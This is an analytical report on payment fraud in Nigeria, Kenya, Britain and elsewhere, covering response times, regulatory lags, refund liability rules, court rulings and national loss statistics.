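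These results depend on the forgery tools that criminals had at the time. A bank that relies on Wema's figure from early 2024 would need to retest its check against current face-swapping software. A 24-hour payment limit doesn't need retesting, because better software can't shorten the wait.

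## How fast does each side adapt?

A bank has minutes to react to a theft. A provider needs days or months to change its controls after a new kind of fraud appears, and a regulator needs months or years to change the rules for everyone. AI could speed up some of this work much more than the rest.

### The first hour after a theft

In January 2026, Nigeria's payments industry agreed to cut its fraud response time to less than 30 minutes, according to allAfrica. The target is not legally binding. In June 2015, more than ten years earlier, the Central Bank of Nigeria had told banks and payment companies to set up fraud desks.

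An instant transfer takes seconds, so the thief always has a head start. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank in Britain over eight weeks in 2024. Nearly 28% of the money these accounts received left within 15 minutes, and another 25% within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day. Lloyds supplied the data and paid for the research. Nigerian criminals may move money faster or slower than British ones.

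If money leaves at a steady rate between the 15th and 60th minutes, about 36% has gone after half an hour. A bank that froze every mule account 30 minutes after the money arrived could save at most 64%. But the bank's 30 minutes start only when someone reports the theft. According to BusinessDay, the Nigerian fintech company PalmPay found that only 33% of customers report or take the right action on the same day.

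Suppose that third reported instantly, everyone else reported a day later, and the money moved at the British speeds. Banks could then save about 31% of the money if they responded in 30 minutes, compared with 15% if they took a day. If every victim reported instantly, the 30-minute response could save 64%, so getting victims to report sooner would gain about twice as much as speeding up the banks' response.

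After stolen money leaves the first account, the next bank can sometimes freeze it, but banks can't freeze cash that has been withdrawn. In Nigeria, withdrawals made up 77% of the value lost in 2023, according to NIBSS's *2023 Annual Fraud Landscape* (2024). That share overstates how often thieves choose cash, because it covers only money that nobody recovered.

The law can also slow a freeze. According to TechCabal (2024), Nigerian banks and fintech companies work with the police and use court orders to make a receiving bank freeze an account or reverse a payment, which would rarely take less than 30 minutes. But the Court of Appeal has confirmed that a bank may restrict an account over suspected fraud without a court order, if the bank's terms and the CBN's rules support it (Orlu, Jarigo and Onyishi, *Freezing Bank Accounts in Nigeria*). Banks still have a reason to check court orders before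 acting on them, because a High Court has held that a bank is negligent if it enforces an order from a court without jurisdiction.

Recovered money isn't always safe either. In May 2023, one fintech company lost ₦146 million it had recovered for its customers after someone broke into the account where it kept the money.

Safaricom runs both wallets in most Kenyan thefts, so it doesn't have to wait for another company. A customer who asks for a reversal in the M-Pesa app can expect an update within two hours, according to Safaricom's *M-PESA Reversal*. If the money moved as fast as it does in Britain, more than half would have moved by then. Customers can use automated reversal only within 24 hours of the payment, according to People Daily's *M-Pesa transactions that are ineligible for reversal by Safaricom*.

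Even people who received money by accident often moved it before Safaricom could help the sender. CGAP's *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers* reports that most had withdrawn the money or passed it on by the time the sender's call got through. Safaricom responded with Hakikisha, which lets senders check the recipient's details before the payment goes through. After the company refined the feature, reversal requests fell from 12,000 to 4,000 a day, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom’s big fix*.

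Fraudsters try to leave no time for such a check. Kipkemoi describes a teacher who received a fake M-Pesa deposit message in January 2021. Her phone rang before she could open it.

Published recovery figures rarely include how long anyone took to react. In December 2025, criminals targeted more than ₦3 billion at the Nigerian bank FCMB and got ₦677 million, roughly a fifth, according to News Express' *FCMB limits exposure in fraud attempt*. The article praises the bank's monitoring but doesn't separate the money the bank blocked from the money it recovered later. Indian authorities have recovered about 41% of nearly 200 billion rupees that passed through mule accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Deploy AI to Chase Stolen Funds After Instant Payments Clear*. Nigerian institutions recovered 31% of stolen money in 2025, though the two countries count differently.

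A fraud desk also has to work at night. Adedayo Aluko, a compliance specialist, writes in Nairametrics' *How fraud drains millions overnight* (2026) that dormant accounts often become active around 2 a.m., when fewer staff are watching, and that the money is gone by morning.

### How soon a provider can change its controls

The clearest measurement comes from Nubank, a digital bank with more than 131 million customers in Latin America. Its fraud analysts used to depend on engineers to add each new fraud rule, which took three to five weeks. Nubank then connected AI agents to its fraud system so that analysts could describe a rule in ordinary language, and adding one now takes one or two days, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Fraud Detection Platform Scaling to 450M+ Daily Events* (2026).

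That is at least ten times faster, but AI may not be the only reason, because Nubank had also moved its rules out of the program's code and into settings that are easier to edit. The figures come from the company and measure the time it takes to introduce a rule, not to notice a new fraud.

A fast change can also do damage quickly. Nubank's system handles more than 450 million events a day, so a rule that wrongly flagged one event in a thousand would raise 450,000 false alarms in its first day. According to InfoQ (2025), the British bank Monzo can test new rules on past data before they go live, and it builds its controls as separate modules to limit the harm from a faulty one. But past data can't show how fraudsters will respond to a new rule.

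Retraining a model takes longer than adding a rule. The system in *SHERLOCK* took about a week to recover, although it starts retraining automatically. Most companies don't have an automatic trigger. *When to Retrain* notes that they commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because they have little evidence on when a more sophisticated approach works better. If a company retrains monthly and a fraud begins on a random day, retraining starts 15 days later on average.

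Other companies may take much longer to hear about the new fraud. Many mobile money providers report fraud to their regulators only once a year, according to GSMA's *Fraud reporting template*. GSMA wants them to report both the fraud and the measures they took, in real time, so that regulators can warn everyone else.

### Writing a rule for the whole industry

Nigeria's standards for automated anti-money-laundering systems will take almost three years to go from draft to full compliance at every institution. The Central Bank of Nigeria published a draft on May 20, 2025 and closed the consultation on June 13, according to *Combating Anti-Money Laundering Through Automation* (2025) by the Nigerian law firm Templars. It issued the final version on March 10, 2026, and institutions had to file their plans by June 10. Commercial banks must comply fully by September 10, 2027, and other institutions,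 including mobile money operators, by March 10, 2028, according to Templars' *Automated AML Solutions in Nigeria* (2026).

The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Issuance of Baseline Standards for Automated Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Solution* (2026) requires every institution to run automated monitoring suited to its size and risk. The system must compare payments with what the institution knows about the customer, such as occupation and declared income. A student's account that suddenly received ₦5 million would stand out, though the same sum might be normal for a wholesaler.

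The standards require fraud monitoring to work in real time or close to it. They define real-time monitoring as fast enough to stop a suspicious payment, for example before the money settles irreversibly. An institution can keep its fraud and anti-money-laundering systems separate, but they must exchange warnings. Institutions must be able to update their fraud rules as new frauds appear.

The standards allow AI but don't require it. An institution that uses AI models must have someone independent validate them at least once a year and after any significant change. It must also document why it chose its alert thresholds. These checks guard against bad models but add work to each change, so a Nigerian bank may struggle to match Nubank's one or two days.

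The CBN lets each institution set its own limit on how long a high-risk alert can wait for a decision, so the 30-minute target does not apply to that wait. One bank could allow 20 minutes and another a day.

The instant-payment rules took much less time. The Central Bank of Nigeria issued them on March 12, 2026, and they took effect 111 days later, on July 1. A payment limit is easier to build than a monitoring system. But in April 2024 NIBSS had already advised banks to limit payments from wallets, and its report on 2024 recommended tighter limits on dormant and little-used accounts, according to Okay.ng's *Digital Fraud Surge*.

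### How long each answer took

The table compares the first dated evidence of several frauds with the main response to each. "By" means that the fraud probably started earlier, so the lag is a minimum.

| Country | Fraud | On record | Answer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Calls from strangers about fake prizes | By January 2015 | Phone numbers masked, announced 2024 and complete by 2026 | At least 9 years |
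| Kenya | SIM swaps | By March 2020 | SIM-Swap-Check for banks, March 2023 | At least 3 years |
| Nigeria | Cloned bank cards | Start unknown | End of new stripe-only cards, April 2009 | Unknown |
| Nigeria | SIM swaps used for account takeover | By 2023 | Device binding and 24-hour limit, July 2026 | At least 2½ years |
| Nigeria | Stolen money spread over many institutions | By 2023 | Real-time monitoring, September 2027 for banks and March 2028 for others | At least 3½ years for banks and 4 for others |

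The date for prize calls comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *As mobile banking soars in Africa, swindlers target anyone with a cellphone*. The article describes a Nairobi cleaner who sent $22 in phone credit to claim a prize of about $2,200, after which the callers asked for another $22. Masking only partly protects against such calls.

The lag for Kenyan SIM swaps may be twice as long as the table shows. The World Bank's *Fraud in Mobile Financial Services* (2017) reports that mobile money providers in neighboring Uganda and in Rwanda already named SIM swaps among their main worries. If Kenyan fraudsters were using them by then, banks waited about six years for a way to check the age of a SIM. Commsrisk, a site about fraud in the phone industry, calls such checks cheap and effective and says companies were slow to adopt them.

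None of these delays was due to difficult technology. Safaricom knew when a customer's SIM had changed and could have told the banks years earlier, and the CBN could have written a ₦20,000 limit into its rules at any time.

### What a delay costs

The cost of a delayed defense is roughly the monthly loss it would prevent, multiplied by the months of delay. Nigerian institutions lost ₦25.85 billion to fraud in 2025, or about ₦2.15 billion a month. If we assume the new monitoring systems would prevent a fifth of that, each month of delay would cost ₦430 million, and the 18 months between the final standards and the banks' deadline would cost ₦7.8 billion ($5.7 million). At the same rate, the 111-day wait for the instant-payment rules would have cost ₦1.6 billion.

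These are upper estimates for the assumed effect, because many banks will install their systems before the deadline. ₦430 million a month is also small for a whole industry. Split among the 163 institutions that NIBSS expected to report fraud in 2023, it is about ₦2.6 million ($1,900) each, and rushing a new system into service could easily cost a bank more than that.

The long deadline looks defensible on the official figures, but they leave out most small losses. If true losses were ten times the reported ones, each month of delay would cost about $19,000 per institution, and a shorter deadline would look much better.

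### How quickly fraudsters switch

Official statistics are too coarse to show how quickly fraudsters respond to a new control. Nigeria's yearly figures show only that losses moved between channels. Its monthly figures for 2023 are little better, because cases rose by 42% from April to May and fell by 47% in June, and NIBSS gives no reason for either change. A bank that introduced a control at the end of May might have credited it with June's fall.

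Confirmed frauds more than doubled within a week in the *SR-Fraud* records, which are weekly data from a single payment system. This suggests that a new method can spread within days. The records don't link the jump to any control, so they can't show how long fraudsters took to get around one.

Sometimes fraudsters don't need to switch. About 60% of the mule accounts in the Lloyds data were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. If Nigerian gangs also prefer established accounts, the 24-hour limit on new accounts will barely affect them. Aluko also describes fraudsters keeping payments just below the amount that triggers an alert, which suggests that they adjust quickly once they work out the threshold.

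Fraudsters don't have to work out a rule that is published. The CBN's circular gave the limit's size, duration and starting date, so they had 111 days to prepare. For example, a gang could have opened mule accounts online before the liveness check became mandatory. Investigators could test for this by checking whether accounts opened between March and June 2026 were more likely to receive stolen money than accounts opened earlier.

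The CBN still had good reasons to publish. Banks needed time to change their apps, and customers needed to know why a payment might fail. A waiting period also works even when fraudsters know about it. But an alert threshold loses much of its value once they know it, so it makes sense that the CBN lets each institution choose its own.

The order of the anti-money-laundering deadlines is harder to defend. Fraudsters know that smaller institutions have six months longer to comply than commercial banks. In Britain, Westmore and Owen found that digital banks and payment firms received a disproportionate share of the money leaving mule accounts. One firm received 20% of the value sent on by instant transfer. If Nigeria's gangs behave the same way, the institutions they are most likely to use will be the last to comply.

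### Does AI speed up fraudsters more than providers?

The measured evidence covers only providers. Nubank cut the time to introduce a rule at least tenfold, but there is no comparable record of how long a fraud gang needs to devise and test a new method, with or without AI. This evidence doesn't prove that providers are gaining more, because companies publicize their successes and gangs don't.

Fraudsters and at least the largest companies seem to have taken up AI at about the same time. Every scam-compound insider whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward used ChatGPT, and Safaricom introduced nine AI detection models in the year to March 2025. Most of the 56 measures that Chang and colleagues found to show signs of success use AI.

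AI could help fraudsters most by making repeated attempts easy. The Nigerian fintech company OPay says its face checks block tens of thousands of attacks a day, according to Techpoint Africa. Even 20,000 a day would be more than seven million a year. If some of those attackers compare what passes with what fails, they can learn a great deal about the check, and OPay would have to keep changing it.

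AI can speed up a provider's work on a new rule without shortening the time it takes to notice the fraud. Suppose a provider needs two weeks of complaints to notice a new fraud and four more weeks to introduce a rule against it. If AI cuts the four weeks to two days, that stage is 14 times faster, but the whole response falls only from 42 days to 16, or by about 60%. To gain much more, the provider would have to learn of the fraud sooner, which depends on customers reporting it and on other institutions sharing what they know.

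Faster rules at one bank also don't bind the bank that receives the money, which may have until March 2028 to install proper monitoring.

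## Who pays for fraud, and does that change the defense?

Suppose a security check would cost a bank ₦40 million a year and save its customers ₦100 million. If customers bear their own losses, the bank gains only a better reputation. If the bank has to refund half of what they lose, the check saves it ₦50 million, which is more than the check costs. Economists therefore argue that losses should fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply.

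In payment fraud, several parties could prevent the same loss, and most of them lose little when it happens. Customers usually bear the loss if they made the payment themselves, so they have a strong reason to be careful. But the recipient's bank or fintech company, which is best placed to recognize a mule account, loses nothing when another bank's customer sends money to such an account.

Phone operators are in a similar position after a SIM swap, because the stolen money often comes from a bank account. If Safaricom owed part of every loss, it would have a reason to give banks unlimited free use of SIM-Swap-Check.

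It is harder to decide whether agents should be liable. Liability would give them a reason to insist on identity cards, even when that meant losing a commission. But they are small traders, and an agent who owed KES 42,700 for one mistaken payout might stop serving strangers. Taking back the commission on fraudulent withdrawals would be a milder penalty.

Sharing the loss weakens each party's incentive to prevent fraud. If two banks each owe half, neither gains by spending ₦60 million on a check that prevents ₦100 million in losses, because it would save only ₦50 million itself, although the two together would gain. But if one bank bears the whole loss, the other has no financial reason to act on evidence that only it can see.

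### Nigeria's draft refund rules

The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Draft Guidelines for Handling Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2025) would make banks, fintech companies and mobile money operators refund some victims of this fraud. The central bank released the draft on November 26, 2025, according to Nairametrics' *CBN proposes 48 hour reimbursement window after APP fraud investigations* (2025). The draft covers every electronic channel, including USSD.

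| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Customer reports the fraud | 24 hours after it happens, with up to 48 more hours allowed |
| Customer's institution notifies the others involved | 30 minutes after the complaint |
| Institutions finish investigating | 14 working days |
| Institutions pay the refund | 48 hours after the investigation ends, and within 16 working days of the report |

The 30-minute deadline matches the industry's voluntary target but covers only the notice, so the receiving institution could still act too late. The draft's stronger measure would let the CBN direct NIBSS to withhold settlement of a fraudulent payment, including from institutions further along the chain. An institution that had already let a mule withdraw the money would then bear the loss.

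The 72-hour limit gives victims a reason to report quickly, while some of the money may still be there. It would be harsh on people who discover a fake investment months later, but the draft lets institutions accept a late report for good reason, which can include when the customer learned of the fraud.

If neither institution is at fault, the two split the refund equally. An institution with inadequate fraud detection that fails to flag or freeze the money owes the full amount. On the average social engineering loss of about ₦560,000, that would raise its share from ₦280,000 to ₦560,000. A small bank that received a thousand such payments in a year would owe at least ₦280 million if all the victims qualified, so the rule would cost institutions that attract mules the most.

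The eligibility test seems to contradict the equal split, which applies only when neither institution is at fault. A customer must meet four conditions, joined by "and", the last of which is that the financial institution failed to use appropriate detection, warning or verification measures that could have prevented the payment. A customer whose bank did everything right would therefore not qualify, so the equal split would almost never apply.

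The CBN may have meant to promise refunds without fault, since the draft's separate list of exclusions doesn't mention customers whose banks did nothing wrong. On the strict reading, though, a victim's refund depends on evidence that the bank's controls were weak. Only the bank holds that evidence, and it investigates the case itself. Deleting the fourth condition, or using it only to decide which institution pays more, would solve the problem.

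The CBN doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The instant-payment rules that took effect in Nigeria in July are separate. Seers reported for Reuters in June that the United Kingdom was still the only country to mandate refunds for APP fraud.

Until the draft takes effect, victims depend on their provider's goodwill or the courts. Anuforo describes a woman who lost ₦340,000 paying for goods that never arrived. When she complained, the payment platform told her to get a court order, but she didn't know how. The draft might help her, because it counts a recipient who has "wilfully refused to fulfil an obligation" as a fraudster.

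### A Kenyan SIM swap reaches the High Court

Kenyan courts have been deciding case by case who pays for fraud. On June 18, 2026, the High Court held a bank and a phone operator jointly liable for a SIM-swap theft of KES 4,418,601 (about $34,000), according to TechCabal's *Kenyan court holds banks, telcos liable over $34,000 SIM swap fraud*.

The victim, Mercy Wairimu Kariuki, banked with Diamond Trust Bank (DTB). On February 6, 2022, fraudsters had her Safaricom number moved to another SIM. She reported the problem to Safaricom the same day and got her line back the next day. By the morning of February 8, the fraudsters had emptied her bank account through mobile transfers and PesaLink, a service for payments between Kenyan banks. They kept each day's total just under the bank's KES 2 million limit.

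HapaKenya's *Safaricom & DTB ordered to pay Ksh. 4.4M to SIM swap fraud victim* (2026) reports that a magistrate's court ruled for Kariuki in March 2024. The court ordered Safaricom to pay KES 2,630,000, about 60% of the loss, and DTB to pay the remaining KES 1,788,601. Justice Asenath Ongeri dismissed both companies' appeals.

DTB argued that every transfer had used the correct PIN, and that the SIM swap was a separate event that broke the link between the bank and the loss. Ongeri answered that a bank "cannot hide behind a customer's PIN" when the transactions are glaringly unusual. These transfers had gone to unrelated people in rapid succession. She also rejected the excuse that part of the theft happened outside business days, because the bank's systems run around the clock. Keeping to the daily limit did not satisfy the bank's duty either.

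Safaricom argued that it couldn't see what happened inside a bank's systems. Ongeri held that Safaricom's lax check on the person who requested the swap was the "direct and proximate cause of the loss." Each company therefore owed Kariuki its own duty of care. Neither TechCabal nor HapaKenya mentions a further appeal.

The ruling puts part of the cost on the company that controls the SIM, in line with the economic argument. It also weakens the legal defense that a control worked as designed. But Kariuki waited more than four years, and few people would go to court over a few thousand shillings. If only one victim in a hundred sues and wins, the companies bear about 1% of the losses.

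Suing can also leave a victim worse off. *Safaricom not to blame for sim swap theft* (Kamau, 2024) reports that Pennah Wanjiru lost KES 21,000 in 2016 after a caller posing as Safaricom staff asked for her PIN. Eight years later she lost her case against the company and had to pay its costs. In *Wachira v Safaricom Company Limited* (Kenya Law, December 2024), the High Court held that a phone operator isn't automatically liable when someone borrows money through a number registered in another person's name.

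Customers have done better when they warned the company and it still failed to protect them. On July 2, 2026, the High Court upheld a judgment against Family Bank for failing to act after a customer reported that fraudsters were draining her account, according to the consumer group Cofek. In an earlier case, thieves withdrew money over several days after a customer reported his phone missing. Safaricom had to pay him KES 452,868, according to Nairobi Law Monthly, and he bore KES 292,812 himself, according to KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network.

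That pattern helps victims of APP fraud less, because they usually don't know there is anything to report until they have paid. Ongeri's reasoning about unusual transactions could still help them, since a payment can be clearly out of character even when the customer makes it. But her case concerned transfers that Kariuki never made, so a court would have to extend her reasoning to payments that customers make themselves.

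### Britain makes its banks pay

Since October 7, 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam. The rules exclude payments abroad, to cryptocurrency exchanges and between a person's own accounts.

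The main study of the results is *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), by the consultancy Frontier Economics. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote most of the rules, commissioned the study. It estimates that the monthly value of APP fraud was 21% lower in the first year of the policy than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million of payments fell from £181 to £116, and the share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

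Before the change, receiving firms generally paid nothing, so their incentives changed most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no progress. This is what the liability argument predicts, but firms with the worst records also had the most room to improve, and some were already under pressure from regulators. The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

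Interviews make the link more convincing. One firm that had not joined a voluntary refund code said the new liability was the main reason it invested in fraud controls. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm added machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. It reported losses about 50% lower than it had forecast. By contrast, firms said a separate policy of publishing their fraud figures had little effect on what they did.

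Firms' total refunds stayed about the same because the higher refund rate offset the fall in fraud. Nearly all the extra cost, an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, was for prevention and administration. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

### Did the fraud fall or move?

Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, seem to show the opposite trend. Seers reports that British APP losses rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they rose another 22%, to £316 million, while unauthorized fraud fell 2%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

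The figures differ partly because the two sources count scams at different times. Frontier counts a scam in the month it happened and includes only those reported within six months. UK Finance counts a claim when the bank closes it, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. Many of the 2025 claims could therefore come from scams that predate the rules. Investment losses rose 40% to £221.5 million that year, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. That rise accounts for about two thirds of the total increase, but other APP losses still rose by about 9%.

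Delay becomes a weaker explanation each time refunds rise again. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest yet, in data that excludes payments made before the rules began (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Late reports could account for part of this, since the number of scams that victims have yet to discover has been growing since October 2024. But Frontier's data on scams ends in September 2025, so its 21% fall may not have lasted.

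Some fraud probably moved beyond the reach of the rules. Losses to APP fraud involving payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. If the policy caused all of this increase, the £39 million would cancel more than half of the estimated fall. On that assumption, Frontier estimates a net effect between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million, after allowing for £18 million in savings on scams that victims had not yet reported.

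Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose much more, from about £59 million to £153 million. But they had been growing since early 2023, before the final rules, and Frontier's main figures already include many of these losses. The policy's effect on total fraud is therefore uncertain. The fall among firms that had previously borne little of the cost is the strongest evidence that liability changes behavior.

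### Do refunds make customers careless?

Critics warned that people would stop checking payments if their bank covered the loss. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness, and 0.5% of claims by value because they concluded that the customer had invented the fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator responded in *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* that there is no evidence of reckless behavior.

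These low numbers are weak evidence, since firms told Frontier that carelessness was hard to establish, and a few suspected more invented claims than they could prove. More important, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and the rest couldn't have been relying on a refund. The objection will get a fairer test as more people learn about the policy.

The effect may still be modest. A refund doesn't remove the shame or distress, and the survey Frontier cites found long-term effects in 85% of victims. Victims also can't be sure of getting a refund. The regulator reports that firms returned 88% of the money in eligible claims, but that figure excludes claims the firms ruled ineligible. When all APP losses are counted, the share refunded ranged from 21% to 94% depending on the firm.

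Nigeria's draft is stricter with customers. It excludes anyone who was negligent, which it defines as taking less care than a competent person ordinarily would. City AM describes the British test as gross negligence, which requires much more serious carelessness. A Nigerian bank could therefore reject far more than 3% of claims, which would discourage carelessness but also give the bank less reason to improve its defenses.

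### When AI does the persuading

A refund rule works even if no one can prove the fraudster used AI, because the bank owes the same amount whether its customer believed a cloned voice or a badly spelled text. If AI makes scams more persuasive, the bank pays more in refunds, and stronger defenses become worth buying.

Better fakes should also shift costs from customers to institutions. Competent people will fall for more of them, so fewer victims will count as negligent. As more banks adopt good detection software, a bank without it will also look more clearly at fault. But if victims have to prove fault, regulators or courts must keep deciding which defenses are adequate as the frauds change. The equal split avoids that problem because the institutions pay even when nobody can identify a failing.

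City AM's headline links the British increase to AI, but the figures group losses by type of scam and don't show which scams used AI. Losses to impersonation scams, where cloned voices should help most, fell 12% in 2025. Romance scam losses rose 23%. That fits the evidence that AI is good at long written conversations, although romance scams can also take months to come to light, so some of those losses may come from earlier scams.

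Making banks liable leaves out the companies whose services scammers use to reach victims. In Britain, 30% of APP fraud by value and 69% by number of cases starts on online platforms, and another 31% by value starts with calls and texts. A platform that sells an advertisement for a fake investment video earns money from it and owes nothing under the refund rules. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the banks call for tougher duties on the largest platforms. Banks would save money if platforms prevented more fraud, but they are right about the gap in the rules. Kenya's High Court went further than the British rules by making a phone operator pay the larger share.

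Liability can also push banks to block too many payments. Under Nigeria's draft, an institution that misses a mule account may owe the whole loss, but the draft sets no compensation for customers whose money is frozen by mistake. Frontier found that extra checks in Britain fell mainly on customers and payments considered risky. In Nigeria, those customers could be people with irregular incomes, so a deadline for releasing frozen money would help.

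### Does liability reward concealment?

Fewer Nigerian institutions now report fraud to NIBSS, and Anuforo writes that some have reported none. Making institutions liable could make reporting worse. If victims can claim only when an institution has failed, a record that it ignored an alert becomes evidence against it. A bank might then keep poorer records, blame the customer, or classify the case as a dispute over goods. British firms ruled 31% of claims ineligible in the first 18 months. Many of those decisions were probably right, but the firms making them would have had to pay the claims they accepted.

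Shared liability also gives banks a reason to disclose fraud. A victim's bank can collect half the refund from the recipient's institution, but only by notifying it of the case. The claim then leaves a record at both, and the CBN could compare their reports. If one bank reported sending ₦500,000 to a mule account at another that reported nothing, the CBN could investigate the mismatch. British regulators can't yet do this because their refund data comes only from sending firms.

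Nigeria's draft would require quarterly reports on APP fraud and penalize both the bank and the individual responsible for a false or incomplete report, though it doesn't set the amounts. Insider theft would still be easy to hide, because there may be no customer demanding a refund and no second bank that owes half of it.

If refunds lead more victims to report fraud, Nigeria's recorded losses will rise at first. Britain's APP losses alone were about 0.012% of payments after the policy began, roughly five times the rate Nigeria recorded for all fraud in 2025, and part of that gap is probably unreported Nigerian fraud. The draft would then conflict with the CBN's promise to cut losses below 0.001% by 2028, because a bank that refunded and reported every victim would add more to recorded losses than one that turned victims away.

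## How far do these lessons carry beyond Kenya and Nigeria?

Criminals everywhere can use much the same AI, yet in 2025 fraud losses rose in South Africa and Ghana and fell in Singapore.

| Country | What the figures cover | Cases in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Money in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Digital banking fraud at nine banks | 110,074 | +13% | R2.4 billion | +29% |
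| Ghana | Fraud at payment providers, including mobile money companies | 24,124 | +54% | GH¢37 million | +95% |
| Singapore | All scams reported to the police | 37,308 | −28% | S$913 million | −18% |

South Africa's figures come from SABRIC, a crime information center run by the country's banks, as TechCentral reported them in August 2026. Ghana's come from the central bank's yearly fraud report, which Ntow (2026) summarizes in *Collective action key to tackling financial sector fraud*. Singapore's come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The three counts cover different crimes, so only their trends are comparable.

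The average theft grew by 13% in Singapore, 15% in South Africa and 27% in Ghana. As in Nigeria, larger average thefts are evidence against a surge in small automated scams, but the average can rise even when there are many small thefts. In Australia, total losses rose by 7.8% in 2025 while the median loss fell from A$500 to A$400, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). The number of reports that involved a loss rose by 11%.

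### Did South Africa's losses fall in 2024?

SMART Estate Security's *SABRIC Annual Crime Statistics 2024* (2025) reports that financial crime losses in South Africa fell by almost 18%, from R3.3 billion in 2023 to R2.7 billion in 2024, and that SABRIC credited better prevention. The fall is probably an accounting error.

SABRIC's *Annual Crime Statistics 2024* gives "actual losses" of R2.72 billion, the sum of digital banking fraud (R1.88 billion), fraudulent applications for credit (R0.80 billion), and robberies and burglaries (R0.04 billion). This leaves out R1.47 billion of card fraud, which SABRIC lists as a potential loss. Including it brings the total to R4.19 billion.

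The R3.3 billion for 2023 almost certainly included card fraud. Otherwise, losses on credit applications would have had to fall by more than 60% in 2024, but SABRIC reported that actual losses on unsecured credit more than doubled. Measured the same way in both years, total losses probably rose by about 27%.

Digital banking fraud in South Africa more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, from R735 million. The loss rate probably rose too, since digital payments are unlikely to have tripled in three years. This makes South Africa the strongest counterexample to the stable loss rates found in Nigeria. SABRIC blamed generative AI for part of the 2024 surge but described cloned-voice scams as "isolated." Most of the methods it describes are older, such as fake calls from the bank, stolen phones, and people in uniform who ask shoppers to type a PIN into a tablet to join a loyalty program. SABRIC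 also found that every reported case on banking apps began with social engineering, not a breach of the app.

In South Africa, as in Nigeria, thefts through internet banking are few but large. They made up 8.5% of South Africa's digital fraud cases in 2025 but 28.6% of the money lost, averaging about R73,600 a case, compared with R17,400 on apps. SABRIC links the gap to large business payments. Payment limits that apply only to apps, like Nigeria's, would not affect these thefts.

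### Ghana's mobile money

Ghana is a closer match for Kenya, because phone companies run its largest mobile money services. It also publishes enough data to calculate a rough loss rate, shown in the table as the money involved in fraud at payment providers divided by the value of mobile money payments.

| Year | Mobile money payments | Money involved in fraud | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GH¢1.0 trillion | GH¢25.7 million | 0.0026% |
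| 2023 | GH¢1.9 trillion | GH¢16 million | 0.0008% |
| 2024 | GH¢3.0 trillion | GH¢19 million | 0.0006% |
| 2025 | GH¢4.5 trillion | GH¢37 million | 0.0008% |

The payment totals come from MyJoyOnline and Rainbow Radio's *Mobile money transactions cross GH¢4.5 trillion mark in 2025* (2026), and the 2023 fraud figure comes from MyJoyOnline. The 2022 fraud figure is the national total of GH¢82 million minus the GH¢56.3 million that the Ghana Association of Banks' *2025 BoG Fraud Report* (2026) gives for banks and smaller deposit-takers.

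Ghana's fraud rate fell by three quarters in two years, then rose by more than a quarter in 2025. The number of frauds grew in step with payments that year, so the rise came from larger thefts. Graphic Online's *75 Bank staff dismissed as fraud cases surge 48%* reports rises of 98% in cases and 42% in value for payment providers. These figures match the change since 2022, not since 2024, so the average theft shrank by about 28% over that longer period, even before adjusting for inflation. Ghana's rate is about a third of Nigeria's, though both depend on what institutions choose to report.

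British card payments show the same pattern over a longer period. UK Finance reports that card fraud fell from 0.084% of spending in 2016 to 0.057% in 2025, while the number of cases doubled. Criminals took less in each case, partly because they could no longer make large purchases with stolen card details alone.

### Did fraud move or simply grow?

The Bank of Ghana says fraud has "migrated" to payment providers. In 2025 the money involved in fraud fell by GH¢18 million at banks and rose by the same amount at payment providers, but the crimes were different. The largest item at the banks was cash suppression, in which staff keep cash that customers have paid in. Bank staff who can no longer do this don't turn to phone scams instead. Banks and smaller deposit-takers recorded 406 fewer cases, while payment providers recorded 8,451 more, so most of the new fraud must have come from growth in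 mobile money.

It would be easy to make the same mistake with South Africa's figures. A TechCentral headline says that bank robberies and cash machine bombings collapsed "as criminals go digital." But cash losses from attacks on machines fell by only about R17 million in 2025, while digital claims rose by more than R500 million. SABRIC attributes the fall in attacks to the arrest of nearly 50 suspects. Some robbers did change targets, but they moved from machines to people, not to software. Robberies of customers around a bank visit or cash withdrawal rose by 43%.

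Better evidence of displacement comes from places where a defense blocked one route and left another open. In Britain, scams that divert a payment meant for a real person or company fell from more than half of APP losses in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025. Losses to scams in which the victim pays the person she intended to pay, such as a fake seller or investment adviser, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. Name checks help only against the first kind. The two changes may have separate causes, and many investment scams counted in 2025 began earlier, but the timing is consistent with displacement. In Ireland, APP fraud grew from 35% to 45% of the value of payment fraud in one year, according to the Central Bank of Ireland.

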